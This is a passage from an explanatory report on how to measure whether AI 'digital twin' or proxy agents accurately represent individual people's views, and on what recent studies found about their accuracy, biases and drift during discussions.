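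An example adapted from Peng and colleagues shows how agents' answers can correlate perfectly with people's answers and still all be wrong. Two neighbours of similar age and income rate their support for the charge on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. One answers 2 and the other 4. Agents that know only their demographics answer 3 for both, so each is one point out. Agents with full profiles answer 3 and 5. Each is still one point out, so accuracy is unchanged, but the agents now put the neighbours in the right order and the correlation is 1. That would satisfy a market researcher who wants to know which customers are keener, but the second neighbour would object that she is neutral and her agent is in favour.

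Correlation can also be calculated within one person, across questions, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used. The within-person figure is usually much higher, because almost everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others, and an agent can score well by predicting which. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated it both ways for twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data. The correlations were medium to large within a person, but most were below 0.30 across people, and on about half of the tasks the across-people correlations were no better than random answers would produce. In Park and colleagues' economic games, interview-based simulations correlated at 0.48 with participants when the researchers compared each person's five choices, but at only 0.11 when they compared people within each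 game.

### Dividing by self-consistency

People do not always agree with themselves. Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later, and it seems unfair to expect an agent to match someone better than they match themselves. Many studies therefore report

ratio = agent's agreement with the person ÷ person's self-consistency

*Twin-2K-500* put participants' self-consistency at 81.72% and the twins' accuracy at 71.7%, a ratio of about 87.7%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites that ratio beside one of 86% for an earlier version of Park and colleagues' interview-and-survey agents. Both ratios make the agents seem almost as good at matching participants' answers as the participants themselves.

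If an agent matches 68% of a person's answers, and the person repeats 80% of their own answers when asked again, the agent's ratio is 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. If 60% of the person's answers match the most common answer in the population, a program that always gave the most common answer, using no information about the person, would have a ratio of 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75.

| | Matching answers | Ratio to self-consistency | Share of the gap closed |
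|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer every time | 60% | 0.75 | 0 |
| The agent | 68% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| The person, asked again | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column subtracts the majority score from both numbers before dividing: (68 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.40. By this measure, the agent is two-fifths of the way from knowing nothing about the person to matching them as well as they match themselves. The 0.40 figure describes what the agent has learned about the person much better than 0.85 does.

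The ratio's second fault is that self-consistency isn't really a ceiling on an agent's accuracy. Suppose someone answers yes to a certain kind of question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Asked two such questions, they give two yeses with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and two noes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree with themselves 82% of the time. An agent that always answers yes matches them 90% of the time. Its ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.10, but that doesn't make it a better likeness of the person than their own answers are.

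This happens because the person's wavering affects both sets of answers compared for self-consistency, but only one of the two compared for the agent's score. If a person gives the possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their self-consistency is p₁² + p₂² + …, while the best possible agent always picks the most likely answer and scores the largest p. The sum of squares is never greater than the largest p. If every question were yes or no and the person in the table wavered equally on all of them, a self-consistency of 80% would imply a true ceiling of about 89% for the agent's score. The agent's 68% would then be about 77% of what was possible.

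Ratios of correlations go wrong in a similar way. An agent that knew a person's settled view perfectly would still be compared with one noisy answer, and its expected correlation would be the square root of the retest correlation, which is higher than the retest correlation itself. Spearman's correction allows for this:

corrected r = r ÷ √(person's retest correlation × agent's repeat correlation)

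For survey items with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' best prompted simulations correlated with participants' answers at 0.64, and participants' own retest correlation was 0.76. Correcting the 0.64 for unreliability gives 0.74. Almost all of that correction comes from the participants' inconsistency, because the simulations hardly varied when run twice. Dividing by 0.76 instead of its square root would have given 0.84.

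Averaging can inflate the ratios further. On personality traits, the same simulations had an average correlation of 0.86 and participants' retest averaged 0.95, which suggests a ratio of about 0.91, but Park and colleagues report a normalised figure of 1.00. This is probably because they calculated each person's ratio before averaging, so a few people with very unstable answers produced very large ratios. In an earlier analysis of 100 participants, simulations given only a fifth of the interview had a ratio of 1.10 on numerical questions, although their raw correlation was 0.85 and participants' own was 0.98. Park and colleagues had preregistered the ratio, but the current version of their paper reports raw accuracy first and gives self-consistency beside it, which is better because readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

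Self-consistency also depends on how long researchers wait before asking again. After an hour, people may remember their answers. After two years, some will have changed their minds for good reasons, and counting those changes as noise would hide errors an agent makes because it is out of date. Park and colleagues waited two weeks. On 108 of 131 questions, their participants' consistency was higher than the reliability estimated from General Social Survey panels that re-interviewed people two years apart. A two-week figure is a sensible benchmark for an agent built this month, but it can't show how long the agent will stay accurate.

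An agent can answer consistently without representing its person accurately. When Park and colleagues ran their simulations twice, they got the same survey answer about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the people, so an agent may give a consistent answer to a question on which its person is undecided.

### What to compare the agent with

An agent's score means little without the scores of simpler methods. The simplest of these, always giving the sample's most common answer, is a strong baseline. On Park and colleagues' survey questions, it matched 59.3% of participants' answers, compared with 35% for random guessing. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The 59.3% and 79.5% are close to the 60% and 80% in the worked case above.

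An agent that has read two hours of Ana's interview may still answer as a typical woman of her age who drives to work. To test for this, researchers build a second agent that has only those demographic facts. Peng and colleagues also built one with no personal information, to measure the model's default answers. The default agents scored 0.734, the demographic agents 0.746 and the agents with full profiles 0.748. Looking at the last score alone, or comparing it only with the 0.629 for random answers, would make the profiles seem much more useful than they were.

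The most direct test is to give the agent another person's profile and see how much its accuracy falls. Suppose Ana's agent matches 68% of her answers when given her profile and 66% when given that of a neighbour of the same age, sex and politics. Only two percentage points depend on anything particular to Ana. If the score with the neighbour's profile fell to 55%, the agent would clearly be using what she told it. Swapping profiles keeps the length and format of the prompt the same, whereas replacing the profile with a short list of demographics changes both.

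Researchers can also check whether an agent's answers are closer to its person's answers or to the model's default answers. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics gave the same answer as a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time and the same answer as the person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, the figures were 64% and 73%. This check is especially useful for proxy agents, because an agent that falls back on the model's default answers gives those answers an extra vote.

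High agreement between digital twins and the people they represent may contain no information about individuals. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, twins that always answer yes will be right 90% of the time but won't help identify the other 10%. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies how to combine real answers with those of twins when estimating a population average. Its method chooses how much weight to give the twins' answers based on how much they reduce the uncertainty of the estimate. In the Twin-2K-500 data, the twins agreed with their people fairly well on average, but the best weight was zero on 26 of the 68 questions, so discarding the twins' answers to those questions would have worked just as well.

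Those 10% are the people who most need a good agent. Two agents can treat them very differently and still get the same average score. Suppose again that a person sides with the majority on 60% of questions. One agent gets all of those questions right and 20% of the rest. Another gets 90% of the majority questions right and 35% of the rest. Both score 68% overall. In a discussion, the second would more often raise something the group wouldn't have heard from anyone else, though it would also invent some disagreements. A test should report accuracy separately for questions where the person agrees with the majority and questions where they don't.

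In their study of Facebook posts and personality, Di Cursi and colleagues similarly compared models with values drawn from the general population and scored people with low, middling and high traits separately. The models did better near the middle of the scale. At the extremes, they often stayed close to average values, or did well at one end and badly at the other. A model could therefore have a low average error and still be inaccurate for people with unusually low or high traits.

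### Matching the outcome

All these measures compare what the agent and the person would say, whereas Jarrett and colleagues propose comparing the outcomes that would result. They define a decision mechanism as any procedure that takes the current state of a discussion and what the participants say, and produces the next state. The last state is the outcome. A vote count is a mechanism with one step, while an AI mediator like the Habermas Machine has several, because it goes through rounds of drafting and criticism.

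Here x is the state, u is what the participants say, and τ is the mechanism. The participants' behaviour, π*, gives the probability that they will say u in state x. Replacing one or more participants with agents produces a new behaviour, π̃, which can be equivalent to π* in three ways.

**Exact clone.** The agent has the same probability as the person of saying anything, in every state:

π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for all u and x

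Jarrett and colleagues consider this both "too strong" and "too weak" as a way to evaluate an agent. It is too strong because the agent would have to reproduce Ana's typing errors, which make no difference to the decision. It is too weak because small differences can build up over a discussion. An agent with a 95% chance of staying on Ana's course in each round would have only a 60% chance of staying on it for ten rounds. This second objection applies only to near-clones, since a perfect clone has no differences to build up, but a near-clone is all that anyone can hope to train.

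**Equivalence by transitions.** Here the comparison is made one round at a time. Choose any way Q of scoring a state together with what people say in it. From the same starting point, the expected score after the next step must be the same with the agent as with the person:

E[Q(x′, u′)] under π̃ = E[Q(x′, u′)] under π*

where x′ is the next state and u′ is what the participants then say. This must hold for every mechanism and every scoring on an agreed list.

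**Equivalence by expected payoffs** requires that, for every mechanism on the list, the participants' expected payoffs from the decision are the same whether the agent or the person took part. The process leading to the decision can differ.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that each of these classes contains the one before:

exact clones ⊆ equivalent by transitions ⊆ equivalent by expected payoffs

A clone behaves identically, so it passes any comparison of a single round. An agent that passes every round also passes at the end, because a discussion is a series of rounds. (The proof needs the list of scorings to include those that come from working backwards from the final payoffs.)

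The reverse doesn't hold, since an agent can be equivalent by expected payoffs but not by transitions. Suppose Ana varies her sign-offs and her agent always signs "Kind regards", but is otherwise identical. If sign-offs never affect anyone's payoff, the agent is equivalent by expected payoffs. But a scoring that gives a point for any sign-off other than "Kind regards" would give Ana a higher expected score, so the agent isn't equivalent by transitions. The published proof uses the same construction in general form. Jarrett and colleagues also show that if the list includes every conceivable mechanism and scoring, only exact clones are equivalent by transitions. They prefer the payoff version because it can still allow harmless differences.

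Since no agent will match perfectly, they turn the payoff version into a measure of how far it falls short:

representativity(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(outcome)] under π*, E[Q(outcome)] under π̃ )

Here Q is a payoff from the final outcome, and L measures the difference, for example as the absolute difference between two numbers. The formula takes the largest difference across all combinations of mechanism and payoff on the list. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and zero means that no combination on the list could distinguish the agent's effect from the person's.

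### A dissenter in a majority vote

Suppose five residents vote on the charge. Four are in favour and Ana is against, so it passes by 4 to 1. If her agent mistakenly votes in favour, it passes by 5 to 0. The decision and everyone's payoff from it are the same, and the representativity measure is zero. That is a perfect score, even though the agent voted for the charge Ana opposed.

The remedy is to require equivalence under several mechanisms. Let Ana's payoff be 1 if the charge fails and 0 if it passes.

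| Rule | With Ana's vote | With her agent's vote | Difference in expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| Two-thirds majority | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| One ballot drawn at random decides | Fails one time in five | Passes | 0.2 |
| Unanimity | Fails | Passes | 1 |

Under a unanimity rule, Ana could have blocked the charge, so her agent's mistake changes the outcome. Including that rule raises the measure from 0 to 1, because the measure is the maximum over all the rules. The average over the four rules is only 0.3, and a hundred more rules like simple majority would bring it close to zero, while the maximum would stay at 1.

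A tester could also expose the error by keeping simple majority and varying the other four votes. Those votes can fall in 16 ways, and in six of them they split two against two, so Ana's vote decides. Or the tester could count the tally as part of the outcome. Ana may care that the minutes record an objection, even a losing one, and a payoff that reflected this would differ between 4–1 and 5–0.

However, voting rules can't expose errors in an agent's reasons. If the agent votes against the charge but gives the cameras as its reason, it will pass under all four rules in the table. Only a mechanism that responds to reasons, such as an AI mediator, could reveal the mistake, and only if her input affects the mediator's output. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their mediator tended to give little weight to outlying critiques, so replacing one person's critique often made little difference to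 the final statement.

Someone therefore has to choose which procedures the definition lists. If it lists only the procedure in use, an agent that misrepresents every dissenter may still count as accurate. But with an unlimited list, even harmless differences in wording would count as inaccuracies, because some procedure could be made to depend on them. A reasonable list would include the procedures the agent is likely to take part in and at least one in which a single participant can change the result.

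### Asking the represented person

The formula also needs payoffs, which Jarrett and colleagues took from a model that predicts how far each participant would agree with a statement. They describe these predictions as a stand-in for asking people, and conclude that any notion of a representative is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement". The represented person endorses what the agent said if they judge it acceptable as their own.

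Review by the represented person can cover things that can't be checked against recorded answers. No survey records whether Ana would have conceded the point about air quality, but she can read the exchange and object. Low and colleagues think a represented person should be able to do this.

Endorsement is hard to interpret, though, because it is easy to obtain. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents: participation may drive overtrust* (2026) describes interviews in which people helped develop an agent to represent their energy preferences. The interviewer asked them how well it represented them, and planned to compare its survey answers with their own in a follow-up. Collecting both is a sensible precaution, because people who have just spent an hour building an agent have reasons to like it that are unrelated to its accuracy. Ellis and Huang's participants had also already shown how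 badly people can judge which agent will predict them better.

A statement may win approval just by being agreeable. Anthis and colleagues first had their agents write policy statements in 1,000 discussions and asked the personas whether they were satisfied. The personas were satisfied so readily, and the agents agreed so quickly, that the researchers switched to dividing a fixed budget, where one priority could gain only if another lost. The personas were language models, which may be easier to please than people, but most people would also find it hard to reject a vague statement in favour of safety and fairness.

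Endorsement therefore needs baselines as much as agreement does. Ana could read three messages without knowing their source: one by her agent, one by an agent using the profile of a neighbour who also opposes the charge, and one by a model told only to oppose it. Her approval of her own agent's message would show little if she also approved of the other two, but if she approved of neither, it would be good evidence that the agent had captured something particular to her.

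Ana might still accept the agent's statement because it is better than what she would have said. Suppose the agent wrote that the charge was unfair to everyone whose shift starts before the buses do, when Ana had only ever thought about her own shift. She could agree with every word and be happy for it to go out under her name. She would then have endorsed it by the definition above, but a strict comparison with what she would have said herself would count it as an error.

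## How well do present agents predict an individual's views?

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from held-out questions that agents answer outside any discussion, and usually nothing depends on the answers. An agent that does badly on these questions would probably do badly at a residents' meeting too, but doing well on them doesn't show how well it would represent someone in an argument.

### Two studies from 2024

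Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported the first encouraging result in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the original version of their interview study, which used GPT-4o. For each of the 1,052 participants, the model received the full interview transcript and notes it had earlier written on the transcript in the role of an expert, such as a psychologist or political scientist. The agents matched 68.85% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own answers, so the ratio of the agents' accuracy to people's own consistency was 0.85. For agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics, the ratio was 0.71.

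The average includes some very easy questions, because the survey asks about people's lives as well as their opinions. Agents that had read someone's life story got that person's marital status right 97% of the time. They did much worse on topics a residents' meeting might discuss. When asked whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount, they matched 52% of people's answers on mass transport and 44% on highways and bridges.

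The other early study, by Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers were shown random pairs of policies and picked the one they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and the data covered 8,719 choices by 267 people. The researchers fine-tuned six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on part of the data. The best model correctly predicted 76.7% of the choices they had held back.

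Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that a left-wing voter always prefers Lula's policies and a right-wing voter always prefers Bolsonaro's. The models tended to beat this rule, so they had picked up something that it misses, though not necessarily anything about the individual. If one of Bolsonaro's policies was popular with nearly everyone, a model could beat the rule by predicting that left-wing voters would prefer it too, without knowing anything more about each voter.

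The study also didn't test whether a model can learn from a citizen's own data, as Hidalgo wanted digital twins to do. The researchers tested the models on people who were not in the training data, giving them only a description of each person, with details such as sex, age, location and political orientation. Two left-wing women of the same age in the same city would get the same prediction. The study's other main result was that adding the models' predictions to a sample of real choices gave a better estimate of what the participants as a whole preferred than the sample did alone.

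### Nineteen new studies

The Twin-2K-500 dataset lets anyone build agents of real people and test them. Participants answered its 500 questions in about two and a half hours over four sessions. More than half of the questions (279) are about personality, and the rest cover demographics, thinking skills, economic preferences, classic experiments on bias, and prices. In the dataset's first test, the agents were 71.7% accurate. This looked promising, but the test had no demographics-only agents for comparison, and it relied on well-known experiments whose results the model might have memorised.

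Peng and colleagues tried to fix both problems. The 23 researchers designed 19 studies, registered their measures in advance and invited the same people back. Of those invited, 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in each person's place, with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

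The full profiles barely improved accuracy over demographics alone, but they improved correlation a little more. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone and 0.080 for a model with no information about anybody. The 500 answers helped the model tell people apart, but only slightly. Peng and colleagues compare the result to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins weren't reliable about the group either. On 105 of the 164 outcomes, their average answer differed significantly from the people's.

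Changing the set-up made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. The best correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. A summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well.

Zhang and Ma also found little difference between models when they rebuilt the twins from the original dataset. Six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, scored between 67.8% and 72.0%.

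Peng and colleagues' correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable. This is a weakness for an agent meant to speak at public meetings, where both kinds of question are likely to come up.

### The same interviews with a newer model

Park and colleagues have since rerun their study on Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the second half of 2026 that is more recent than any used in the other tests described here. They scored the agents on 150 survey questions and added agents that were given the person's answers to other survey questions.

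| What the agent had to go on | All 150 questions | 67 political questions | Political agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 59% | 0.07 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 62% | 0.16 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 69% | 0.36 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 67% | 0.28 |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 71% | 0.41 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 78% | 0.56 |

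The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Always choosing the most common answer would score 59.3%, the best agents scored 72.8%, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The best agents therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answers and people's own consistency. Agents given only demographics closed about a twentieth of it. On politics, the best agents would disagree with their person on about 29 questions in 100. Agents given only demographics would disagree on 38, and people would disagree with their own earlier answers on 22.

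The agents' stated probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that answers they rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. Such an agent could use these probabilities to judge fairly well when to check with the person it speaks for.

The newer model accounts for only part of the improvement. Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o, but the gain was much the same whether the agent had a full interview and survey or just demographics. Two years of progress in AI don't seem to have made models much better at using what a person tells them. Some of the gain also comes from more consistent answers. GPT-4o gave the same survey answer twice only 79% of the time, and when Park and colleagues corrected for this kind of inconsistency, they could not tell the two models apart on the survey.

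Decision trees, a much older technique, did equally well. Park and colleagues trained them on the survey answers of about 840 other participants, including their answers to the question at hand, and the trees reached 72.6%. With only 200 people's answers, they still reached 69.8%, level with the interviews. So if a city had already asked a few hundred residents about the €5 charge, and had Ana's answers to a long survey, it could predict her opinion without a language model. The language model's advantage is that it doesn't need other people's answers, which won't exist for a proposal first made tonight.

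Three of the study's authors co-founded the digital-twin company Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### What the agents get wrong

Peng and colleagues sorted their twins' errors into five distortions, and Park and colleagues then looked for the same five in their own agents.

The twins were too alike. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's did. Their answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no profile (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252). Giving Opus 5.5 agents the interviews and surveys largely fixed this. Their answers varied 87% as much as people's, compared with 70% for agents given only demographics, and they matched the person's answers more often than they matched the model's default.

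**Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographics, at a distance of 0.132. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model relies on what is typical of someone's group and makes little use of everything else. Some of this closeness is inevitable, since the same model produced both sets of answers and its general tendencies affect both. But Park and colleagues also found traces of stereotyping. Their agents given only an interview or only a survey agreed slightly more often with the demographic prediction than with the person. Agents given both sources agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the demographic prediction (69%).

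Even those agents' opinions followed the left–right scale too closely. The average correlation between attitudes and position on the scale was 0.26 among people but 0.38 among the agents. A conservative who likes bus lanes might therefore have an agent that doesn't.

**Ideological bias.** Some errors leaned in one direction. The twins were more likely than people to think that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. If 1,000 agents all favour algorithms slightly too much, their errors won't cancel out in a vote as random errors can.

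Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in agents that had both interviews and surveys. These agents still expressed a more positive view of other people than their participants did, while agents with only interviews expressed a slightly more cynical one.

**Hyper-rationality.** On questions with a correct answer, the twins also tended to give it, whether or not the person could. Zhang and Ma found the same in a classic experiment where people see a high or low number before estimating how many countries Africa has. The number normally pulls people's guesses towards it, but Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95% of the time. In another scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because harm from acting feels worse to them than harm from doing nothing. On five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. How closely the twins matched people depended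 heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 such effects, while Gemma 4 31B reproduced only five.

Ana wrongly thought the charge was €10. A proxy agent with this distortion will always use the right figure, so it will argue as a better-informed Ana would, even if nobody decided that it should.

### Who gets the worse agent

The remaining distortion is **representation bias**, meaning that agents are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

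Park and colleagues found a gap of 7.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups when agents using Opus 5.5 had only demographics. The gap was 6.9 points by education and 3.7 by income. When the agents also had interviews and surveys, these gaps fell to 5.2, 2.7 and 2.6 points. Differences between men and women were under one point throughout. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and the gap by race doubled, from 1.8 to 3.6, in agents that had interviews alone.

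The agents were least accurate for people who had not finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000. These people's own answers also changed the most over two weeks. For the agents with the richest data, the accuracy gaps by education, income and politics were no bigger than the gaps in people's own consistency, so the agents may not be biased against these groups, whose answers may simply be harder to predict. Their agents would still vote wrongly more often than other people's, though a service could partly compensate by checking with these users more often. The education figures are also uncertain because only 2.3% of the sample, or about 24 people, had not finished high school.

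The two studies disagree about moderates, who were among the best-predicted people in Peng and colleagues' tests but among the worst-predicted by Park and colleagues' interview-based agents. The scoring may explain this. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, which helps anyone who answers near the middle of a scale if the twins' answers cluster there too. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the survey. Under that scoring, moderates may be harder to predict because their politics is a weaker guide to their other opinions.

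### Why the verdicts differ

Park and colleagues' ratio of 0.85 is higher than Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20 partly because the ratio counts correct answers that anyone could guess. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference. When Park and colleagues calculated correlations across people, as Peng and colleagues did, their interview agents scored 0.56 on personality traits.

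Much of the rest probably depends on how closely the test questions relate to the data the agents are given. Park and colleagues interviewed people about their lives and current issues, then tested the agents on social attitudes and facts about people's lives. Peng and colleagues' profiles were mostly about personality and reasoning, and many of their test questions had little to do with either. Zhang and Ma tested relevance directly by giving models different selections from each person's data and asking them to predict answers to a personality questionnaire. Models given only the answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well as those given the entire record, and models given only demographics did clearly worse.

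The amount of data seems to matter less. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed people's way of speaking, it fell by less than one point. For Ana's agent, ten minutes on how she gets to work would probably help more than another two hours on her childhood.

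Predicting from indirect data is harder. In Di Cursi and colleagues' November 2026 study of Facebook posts, a low average error could hide poor predictions for people with unusual personalities. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's personality scores instead of the posts, it could answer the questionnaire fairly consistently with those scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that GPT-4 could imitate a personality from a description but couldn't reliably infer one from the posts.

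Agents are worse at predicting what people do than what people say about themselves. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the agents' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever data they had. This was about the same as the error of 0.28 from guessing the group's average for every player. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21.

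In one game, people put 74% of their money into a shared fund, while agents given interview and survey data put in 56%. The model put in 50% when it represented nobody, so the agents stayed close to its default. This matters for deliberation because making an offer or a concession at a meeting is more like playing a game like this than filling in a survey.

### Shareholder votes and changes of mind

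Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a small test in a Stanford class of thirty students. The students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that their votes would be used in a test. Each student then spent a class explaining their views to an agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and had the student's preferences in its prompt. On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes, and two matched all ten.

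Both students with perfect scores had made the conversation difficult. One noticed that the agent kept returning to topics she had already covered, and told it to ask about whatever she would find hardest. The other had the agent argue with him. Among their classmates, one wrote a few long answers explaining how to reason about each subject and where that reasoning stopped applying, and another had the agent read her favourite newsletters and write a statement of her values.

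Free Systems puts the odds of two perfect scores by coin-flipping at about 1 in 4,600, but coin-flipping is a weak baseline. If most of the class agreed on most proposals, an agent that always gave the popular answer could have scored above 62%. If all thirty agents had the same 62% chance of getting any vote right, two or more would get a perfect score about 3% of the time. Some agents probably were better than others, but two students are too few to show that their methods were the reason.

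Deliberating for someone also requires knowing what would change their mind, which a vote on a fixed proposal doesn't show. The benchmark *HugAgent* (2025) tests whether models can predict such changes. Its participants answered questionnaires about healthcare, surveillance and housing density, thought aloud in interviews, and then reported how their views would change in hypothetical circumstances. Models had to predict both the participants' present views and the changes they reported.

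Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports the results from 54 people. The best score on present views was 77.56%, but the best on the new circumstances was 68.61%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants matched 85.66% of their own answers two weeks later. The interviews raised GPT-4o's score on the new circumstances from 39.83% to 63.11%. But Qwen2.5-32B's score on the same task fell from 61.79% to 58.96% as the researchers added interview rounds. These models are all at least a year old, so newer ones may do better.

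On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's attitude would change only 49.36% of the time. When it did predict a change, it got the direction right 88.89% of the time. By analogy, Ana's agent might correctly predict that an earlier bus would make her friendlier to the charge, but not whether it would be enough to win her support.

Agents can react too little to circumstances or too much. Zhang and Ma had models predict answers that people gave during the COVID-19 pandemic, and telling the models the date and current events barely changed their accuracy. Park and colleagues found the opposite in five experiments that each changed a detail of a situation to see how much people's answers shifted. Relative to how much answers already varied, the effect on Opus 5.5 agents given interviews and surveys was typically 4.9 times as large as the effect on people. Over a third of the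 excess arose because the agents' answers varied less to begin with, and the rest because the agents reacted more strongly. Such an agent might drop Ana's opposition in return for a concession that would hardly have changed her mind.

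## Does the agent still represent the person once a discussion begins?

Suppose a neighbour at the residents' meeting offers Ana's agent an earlier city bus, but only from next year. Ana has never thought about such an offer, so her agent can't look up her answer. It has to estimate how she would react, decide whether to concede anything, and write a reply. That reply becomes part of the conversation the agent reads before its next turn. If the agent has written that Ana "could probably live with" the charge, it and everyone else may build on that in the next round, even if she would never have conceded so much. Questionnaires rarely have this problem, because a wrong answer to one question usually leaves the next question unchanged.

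### Replacing a single critique

Jarrett and colleagues tested agents that took over only one step of a discussion, critiquing a draft. They had records of 1,662 sessions in which 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five, had looked for common ground on questions such as a tax on wealth above £10 million. The sessions followed the Habermas Machine's cycle of opinions, draft, critiques and revision, and participants never saw each other's opinions or critiques.

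Each agent's input contained the person's opinion on the question, the draft, and the person's writing on other questions. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on critiques by 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462. The models had therefore learned how people in general get from an opinion to a critique, but their only information about each new person came from the prompt. In tests on the smaller model, a person's writing on other questions helped much more than their demographic details.

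One participant supported the wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model made the same point. The smaller one just agreed with the draft and praised its nuance, while the larger model without fine-tuning doubted that there should be a tax at all.

The researchers then ran the mediator again with the agents' critiques and compared the new statements with the originals. With fine-tuned agents, the represented people's predicted approval hardly changed, whether the agents replaced one critique or the whole group's. Models without fine-tuning did clearly worse. A large language model also compared the statements, and its ratings depended on how many critiques were replaced. With one replaced, it rated all the agents about equally, and the weakest was only 13% behind the real critiques. With all of them replaced, the weakest was 30% behind,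 and the larger fine-tuned model clearly beat the others.

Ana's case resembles the single replacement, which is the less informative of the two because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. This limited the harm a bad agent could do, but also how much a good agent could help a dissenter.

A small model predicted the approval figures, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, did the comparisons, so no human judged any of these results. The participants never read the critiques that agents wrote in their place. Jarrett and colleagues intended their agents for simulations, not as substitutes for people in real decisions.

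### When errors build up

An agent that writes only one critique of a draft based on human opinions has no chance to compound its mistakes. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens over a whole conversation. They put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group one controversial topic. Each person privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale and explained their rating. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. Then they gave their private opinion again.

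Each participant's digital twin received the person's demographics, initial opinion and reasons, and first post. In one test, the twin read the real conversation up to some point and predicted the person's next message. In the other, the twins continued the discussion among themselves, reading their own and each other's messages. Their errors were consistently larger in the second test, even after fine-tuning, which is direct evidence that a twin's mistakes lead to further mistakes.

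The twins also changed their views too easily. People tended to move towards the views of whoever they were talking to, but twins based on Llama 3.1 8B moved further. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among these twins. When the same model was fine-tuned on other groups' conversations, it fell by 0.06, slightly less than among people. One participant distrusted mainstream news before and after the discussion. The twin without fine-tuning announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned twin stayed close to the participant's view. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and twins based on a stronger one might shift less.

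*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In 1,320 discussions on topics from 12 citizens' assemblies, groups of five agents ended slightly further apart than they began, whereas people in the real assemblies had come closer together. But these agents represented nobody, and their questionnaire answers at the start differed only about a third as much as people's did, so they had little room to converge.

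In a pilot of 60 more discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas drawn from real survey answers. The agents now started further apart than people do. Discussion brought people's policy preferences together more than their views on the underlying considerations, whereas the agents converged on the considerations but not on the preferences. If Ana's agent behaved like that, it might come to agree with the neighbours about air quality, crowded buses and the city's finances, and still vote as it would have before the meeting. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

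### Drift towards the model default

If agents simply gave way to whoever spoke to them, their errors would go in different directions at different meetings. It would be worse if they drifted towards the model's default, because many people's agents would then shift the same way.

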